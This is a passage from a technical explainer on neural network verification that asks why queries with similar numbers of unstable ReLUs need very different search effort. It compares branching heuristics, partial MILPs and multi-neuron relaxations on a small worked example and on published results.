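The same features predicted whether a counterexample existed much better than they predicted the time. Excluding timeouts, a random forest was right about this for 98% of queries, while always guessing that the image was robust would have been right for 89%.

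Kareem also used the features to choose among four configurations of the MILP solver for each query. The choices were no better than using the best single configuration for every query. When she instead gave the selection program the actual running times as features, it achieved 99% of the possible improvement. This suggests the program worked but the MILP features didn't contain enough information about running time.

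## Why can queries with similar counts need very different amounts of work?

A verifier can close a node as soon as its lower bound on the output passes the property's threshold, no matter how many ReLUs are still unstable. The size of the search therefore depends on how far the root bound is below the threshold and how quickly splits raise the bound, and both can differ between queries with the same number of unstable ReLUs.

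### The distance to the threshold

With linear-program bounds, the small network has four unstable ReLUs (a1, a2, b2 and b3), and the lower bound on y at the root is 7/6. Suppose the verifier keeps those bounds throughout the search and solves a linear program at each node. The table shows the smallest tree that proves each of three properties, all of which are true because the actual minimum of y is 2.

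| Property | Shortfall of the root bound | Fewest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| y > 1 | none | 1 |
| y > 1.4 | 0.23 | 3 |
| y > 1.9 | 0.73 | 7 |

The unstable count is four in every row because the bounds on hidden units don't depend on the property. On a real ten-class classifier, the queries for an image's nine wrong labels also share the same unstable ReLUs. The verifier might still rule out most of those labels at the root and spend the rest of its time on the one whose score comes closest to the correct label's.

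The size of the search tree is sensitive to the shortfall and to how much each split improves the bound. Suppose every split raised the bound by the same amount in both children. Closing a shortfall of 0.6 would take six levels of splits, or 127 nodes, if each split gained 0.1, but twelve levels, or 8,191 nodes, if each gained 0.05. Real splits help one child more than the other and gain different amounts at different depths, so this simple model doesn't predict actual running times.

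If the property is false, splitting cannot close every node, and the search ends when the verifier finds a counterexample. To find one sooner, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give priority to nodes that are deep in the tree or whose bounds are far below the threshold, since these seem most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 queries over five networks, their method was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, and it helped most on false properties. The order matters much less for true properties, because the verifier has to close every node anyway. Two false queries with the same count can therefore take very different amounts of time, because the verifier may reach a counterexample early in one and late in the other.

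### Which ReLUs cause the shortfall?

The next table shows the node count for each of the four ReLUs the verifier could split first, assuming that it makes the best possible choices afterwards.

| First split | Triangle area | Bound if inactive | Bound if active | Nodes to prove y > 1.4 | Nodes to prove y > 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b3 | 1 | 11/6 | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| b2 | 0.625 | 4/3 | 1.5 | 5 | 9 |
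| a1 or a2 | 2 | 7/6 | 1.5 | 5 | 7 |

To prove that y exceeds 1.4, the verifier should split b3 first, because both children then have bounds above 1.4. If it starts with b2, the inactive child has a bound of 4/3, or about 1.33, and needs another split. Starting with a1 is no better, since one child keeps the root bound of 7/6.

A threshold of 1.9 reverses the ranking. Splitting b3 first leads to the largest tree, and splitting a1 and then a2 leads to the smallest. So a ReLU's importance depends on the threshold and on which other ReLUs the verifier will split, as well as on its triangle, the network and the input region.

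We can see why from the error at the root. In linear bound propagation, the gap between the network's output and the linear lower bound at any input is a sum over the unstable ReLUs. Each ReLU contributes the error of its line at that input, multiplied by the weight of its output in the bound. For the small network, the linear lower bound is x1/6 + 4/3, which is lowest along the whole edge x1 = -1.

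At x1 = x2 = -1, the true output is 2, so the bound is too low by 5/6. This error comes entirely from a2, because the other three ReLUs have inputs at the lower ends of their ranges, where their triangles have no gap. At x1 = -1 and x2 = 1, the same error comes entirely from a1. Splitting both a1 and a2 therefore removes the error, but splitting only one leaves the other's error in place.

Splitting b3 helps indirectly. On the inactive side, the weight of s in the bound falls from 5/6 to 1/6, so errors in h1 and h2 affect y much less. This reduction is enough for a threshold of 1.4 but not for 1.9.

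Some unstable ReLUs contribute nothing to the shortfall. Liao and colleagues explain this for ReLUs in the layer directly before the unit that the verifier is bounding. If a lower ReLU output makes the bound worse, the linear program sets the output to the lowest value the triangle allows, which is max(z, 0), the ReLU's true output. Giving this ReLU a binary variable therefore doesn't improve the bound, however wide the triangle is.

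Even when the upper edge does matter, a large triangle may have little error at the point where the relaxation is weakest. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* compares two ReLUs with equal weight on the output. The first has bounds of -2 and 18, and the second has bounds of -4 and 4, so the first triangle has more than twice the area. Suppose the relaxation is weakest at a point where the first ReLU's input is 8 and the second's is 0. The upper edge is then 1 too high for the first ReLU and 2 too high for the second, so the smaller triangle causes twice as much error.

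### Scores and trial splits

A verifier can't search every possible tree to find the best split, so it estimates the value of each one. A common estimate is the BaBSR score, which comes from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Let λ be the amount by which the linear lower bound falls when the ReLU's output rises by 1. Let c be the constant added to the ReLU's input, and let k = u/(u - l) be the slope of the triangle's upper edge. In the form that Liao and colleagues give, the score is

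|k·l·max(λ, 0) + max(0, λc) - kλc|

This score estimates how much a split would raise the constant term of the linear bound in the weaker child. If c is 0 and λ is positive, the score is λ times the largest gap in the triangle. One backward pass through the network gives λ for every ReLU, so the score takes little extra computation.

However, the constant term is only part of the bound, because a split also changes the coefficients of the inputs. On the small network, a1 and a2 each score 5/6, and b2 and b3 each score 0, so BaBSR would split a1 or a2 first. The score doesn't depend on the threshold, so this choice is the same for thresholds of 1.9 and 1.4. It is the best choice for 1.9, but for 1.4 it leads to five nodes instead of three.

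Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) shortlists ReLUs using scores that are quick to compute, then tries splitting each one and computes the resulting bounds. If the verifier tried all four ReLUs in the small network and compared the weaker child's bound from each split, it would choose b3, with a bound of 1.5, over b2 (4/3) and a1 or a2 (7/6 each). But this would be the wrong choice for a threshold of 1.9, where the benefit of splitting a1 appears only after the verifier also splits a2.

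*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the trials to two levels of splits. Lookahead takes more computation, so the verifier uses it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most nodes. In α,β-CROWN, the method tries 15 candidates in each of the first five rounds of branching, then returns to FSB.

The paper compares this version with ordinary FSB on six networks. Among queries that needed branching to prove, the mean time fell by 8–22%, and the number of proofs rose from 411 to 413. The gains are modest, but the baseline already used trial splits. The paper doesn't report node counts.

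Marabou's gains varied more. On a set of 235 queries about patterns of ReLU activity, it solved 47 with lookahead and 30 with BaBSR. But the number solved with lookahead ranged from 36 to 47, with no clear pattern, as settings such as the number of candidates changed, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On one hard query about a network used in computer systems, lookahead cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds. On an easy query from the first set, the time rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds because lookahead took up most of it.

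The verifier's choice of splits doesn't affect either query's initial unstable count. The eightfold speedup on the hard query therefore shows how much the time can change at a fixed count. Better split choices may not be the only cause, because Marabou also uses the bounds from its trials to prove some ReLUs stable, which α,β-CROWN doesn't do in this experiment.

### Splitting at the point of failure

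Counterexample-guided branching looks for the ReLUs that cause the relaxation error at one particular input. When the linear lower bound fails to prove the property, the verifier finds the input where that bound is lowest. If the input region is a box, this takes almost no computation, because the verifier sets each input coordinate to its lower or upper limit depending on the sign of its coefficient. If the real network violates the property at that input, the verifier has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the failure comes from the relaxation.

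Each ReLU's score is the error of its upper line at that input, multiplied by the size of its weight in the bound. The score leaves out errors from the lower line because α,β-CROWN can already reduce those by adjusting the slope α. In a separate test, including both kinds of error raised the mean number of search nodes on one CIFAR-10 network from 578 to 43,855, counting only the queries that both versions solved.

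The table compares the method with BaBSR and FSB, all running in α,β-CROWN. Each entry gives the mean number of nodes, with the mean time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
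| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On the Deep network, both newer methods needed less than 1% as many nodes as BaBSR. The running time changed much less because at least half of the queries needed at most one node with any method, which left little search to reduce. On the Wide network, counterexample-guided branching needed fewer nodes than BaBSR on the median query but more on average, because a few queries became much harder. FSB produced the smallest search trees on all four networks and was the fastest on three of them.

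The small network suggests one reason why targeting a single point can fail. At x1 = x2 = -1, the point the verifier examines, all the error comes from a2, so the method would split a2. That split removes the error there, but the lowest point moves to x2 = 1, where the error comes from a1, and the lowest bound over the region stays at 7/6.

### Binary variables for selected ReLUs

Partial MILPs, which give binary variables to only a few ReLUs, offer a more direct measure of how unequal the contributions are. Liao and colleagues choose those ReLUs with a solution-aware score, calculated from the solution to one linear program. For a ReLU in the layer just before the unit being bounded, the score is

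weight × (output in the solution - max(input in the solution, 0))

For a ReLU one layer further back, they calculate how correcting its output would change the next layer and how that change would affect the unit being bounded. They prove that the score is never less than the improvement from giving that ReLU a binary variable, so a score of 0 guarantees that a binary variable for that ReLU alone would not help.

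In the small network, the linear program's solution has s = 1, so the input to b3 is 0 but its output is 2/3. The score of b3 is 2/3, but giving b3 a binary variable raises the bound on y by only 1/3, from 7/6 to 3/2. For b2, the score and the improvement in the bound are both 1/6.

Liao and colleagues varied the number of binary variables when bounding the third layer of an MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. The results below are for one image. A smaller width means tighter bounds.

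| ReLUs with binary variables | Mean width of the bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373.1 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

The first 20 binary variables gave 71% of the total improvement in about 1% of the time. If all 116 ReLUs had contributed equally, the first 20 would have given about 17%. The other 96 were unstable too, but relaxing them made the bounds only slightly looser.

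The number of binary variables needed depends heavily on how the verifier selects these ReLUs. On one CIFAR-10 image, for a network with 16,634 ReLUs, the solution-aware score needed 10 binary variables to match the accuracy that a score adapted from FSB reached with 22. For this network's final output, Hybrid MILP starts with 45 binary variables and adds more if necessary, up to 300. For the output of the fully connected MNIST networks, it needs only 14 to 17.

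The order in which the solver branches on the selected ReLUs also affects solving time. On the same MILP for a CIFAR-10 image, with the same 50 binary variables, the solver took 253 seconds when it followed the order given by the FSB score and 759 seconds when it followed the solution-aware order. Both runs reached the same bound. Liao and colleagues explain that the solution-aware order suits only the branch that contains the original solution, which is also why the single-point method performs poorly on the small network.

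### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A verifier can also shrink the gap without splitting a ReLU or proving it stable, by using a multi-neuron relaxation, which adds linear inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once. A triangle constrains only one ReLU at a time, so it can't rule out two ReLUs reaching their largest outputs together, even when no input makes that happen.

In the small network, the triangles for a1 and a2 give

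h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2

But a1 and a2 can't both be 2, and taking this into account gives a tighter inequality:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

The sum h1 + h2 is a convex function of x1 and x2, while x1 + 1 is linear, so the difference (h1 + h2) - (x1 + 1) is largest at a corner of the input region. Both sides equal 2 at the corners where x1 = 1 and 0 at those where x1 = -1, so the difference is never positive and the inequality holds everywhere in the region.

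Using it with the old triangles for b2 and b3 gives

y ≥ x1 + 3 - (5/6)(x1 + 1) = x1/6 + 13/6

This is at least 2, which is the exact minimum. The verifier can now prove that y exceeds 1.9 without any splits, although it still counts four unstable ReLUs. Recomputing the hidden bounds with the new inequality would show that b2 is always inactive, but the proof doesn't need this.

Such inequalities take time to compute, and there are many possible groups of ReLUs. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose only two or three ReLUs from one layer at a time, using a score adapted from a branching method. They first find an inequality using the ordinary relaxations, then tighten it by computing a limit for every combination of the chosen ReLUs' phases. They keep the loosest of these limits because it is valid whichever combination occurs.

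Shmuel and Katz illustrate the method on a small network that has both ReLUs and units that compute absolute values. Ordinary linear bound propagation gives a lower bound of -0.15 on the output, which isn't enough to prove that the output is never negative. Eight inequalities involving two ReLUs raise the lower bound to 0.1, which proves the property. They don't report that either ReLU became stable.

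Shmuel and Katz also added the method to Marabou's initial bounding step and tested it on 344 MNIST queries, with a limit of almost four hours each. Marabou solved 301 queries instead of 202. When it generated inequalities for nearly all the units instead of a selected few, it solved only 94 because the preparation took so long. Most of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input instead of outputting 0, and others include units such as sigmoids. None uses only ordinary ReLUs, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the networks discussed here. They don't give unstable counts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from units that became stable.

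Multi-neuron relaxations can't replace branching entirely. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that for some ReLU networks, a gap remains between the computed and exact bounds even when the verifier uses the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer. The gap can be arbitrarily large, and relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. But if the verifier splits the input region, multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds with fewer parts than triangle relaxations need.

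Mao and colleagues also show that adding ReLUs can make a network easier to bound. For any ReLU network, a larger one with a polynomial number of extra ReLUs computes the same function, and a multi-neuron relaxation can bound its output exactly. The difficulty of bounding a network therefore depends partly on how its ReLUs represent the function.

### Would a weighted count predict better?

The unstable count may still set the scale of the problem. If no ReLU is unstable, there is no relaxation error. Each unstable ReLU can add to the error, so networks with more of them will often have looser bounds. This would explain why the count ranked the networks in earlier comparisons fairly well, even though it gives little information about which individual ReLUs matter.

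The lookahead experiments in Marabou give this argument some support, because they use the number of ReLUs that become stable to measure progress. If a trial split fixes m ReLUs in one child and n in the other, its score is

mn/(m + n + 1)

This score favours splits that fix ReLUs in both children. A split that fixes five ReLUs in each child scores about 2.3, compared with about 0.8 for one that fixes nine in one child and one in the other. The larger number of solved queries suggests that changes in the number of unstable ReLUs can help guide a search, at least in Marabou.

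One way to improve the count would be to weight each ReLU by the area of its triangle. The weighted count would reflect the benefit of tightening a ReLU's bounds without making it stable, which the plain count doesn't. But a1 and a2 have the largest triangles in the small network, and splitting either of them first isn't the best way to prove that y exceeds 1.4.

Another option is to multiply each triangle's largest gap by the weight of the ReLU's output in the bound. For the small network, this gives 5/6 each for a1 and a2, 2/3 for b3 and 5/12 for b2, a total of 2.75, but the root bound is only 5/6 below the true minimum. The total is too high because each triangle has its largest gap when the ReLU's input is 0, and the four inputs can't all be 0 at once. The total also stays at 2.75 after the verifier adds the joint inequality for h1 and h2, even though the root bound is then exact.

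Published tests of such weights measure how useful they are for choosing ReLUs, but not how well their sum predicts verification time. One such weight is the width of a ReLU's bounds multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. This is the earlier selection rule that needed about six times as many binary variables as the solution-aware score of Liao and colleagues.

*Counterexample Guided Branching* reports a similar test. One version of its method keeps each ReLU's weight in the bound but replaces the error at the failure point with a measure that doesn't depend on the input. This raised the mean number of nodes from 8 to 11,385 on the CIFAR-10 Deep network. On the Wide network, the mean rose from 52,884 to 96,097, although the median fell from 4 to 3. The replacement measure therefore loses information that matters on the hardest queries.

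Neither paper adds up its scores to predict how long a query will take. Such a sum would also need to account for the threshold, since the weights are the same whether the verifier has to prove that y exceeds 1 or 1.9. The shortfall of the root bound already combines the relaxation errors with the threshold, and the verifier computes it anyway. This fits the finding by Kaulen and colleagues that the initial output bounds were more useful than the unstable count for predicting timeouts.

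The work also depends on how much each split can reduce the shortfall. One possible predictor divides the shortfall by the improvement in the weaker child after the best trial split, which is 1/3 in the small network. For a threshold of 1.4, the shortfall is 0.23, and the predictor correctly gives one level of splits and three nodes. For 1.9, the shortfall is 0.73, and it gives three levels and up to 15 nodes, while the smallest tree has seven. Testing the predictor on real networks would require recording the root bound, trial results and final time for each query, then comparing its predictions with those from the unstable count alone.
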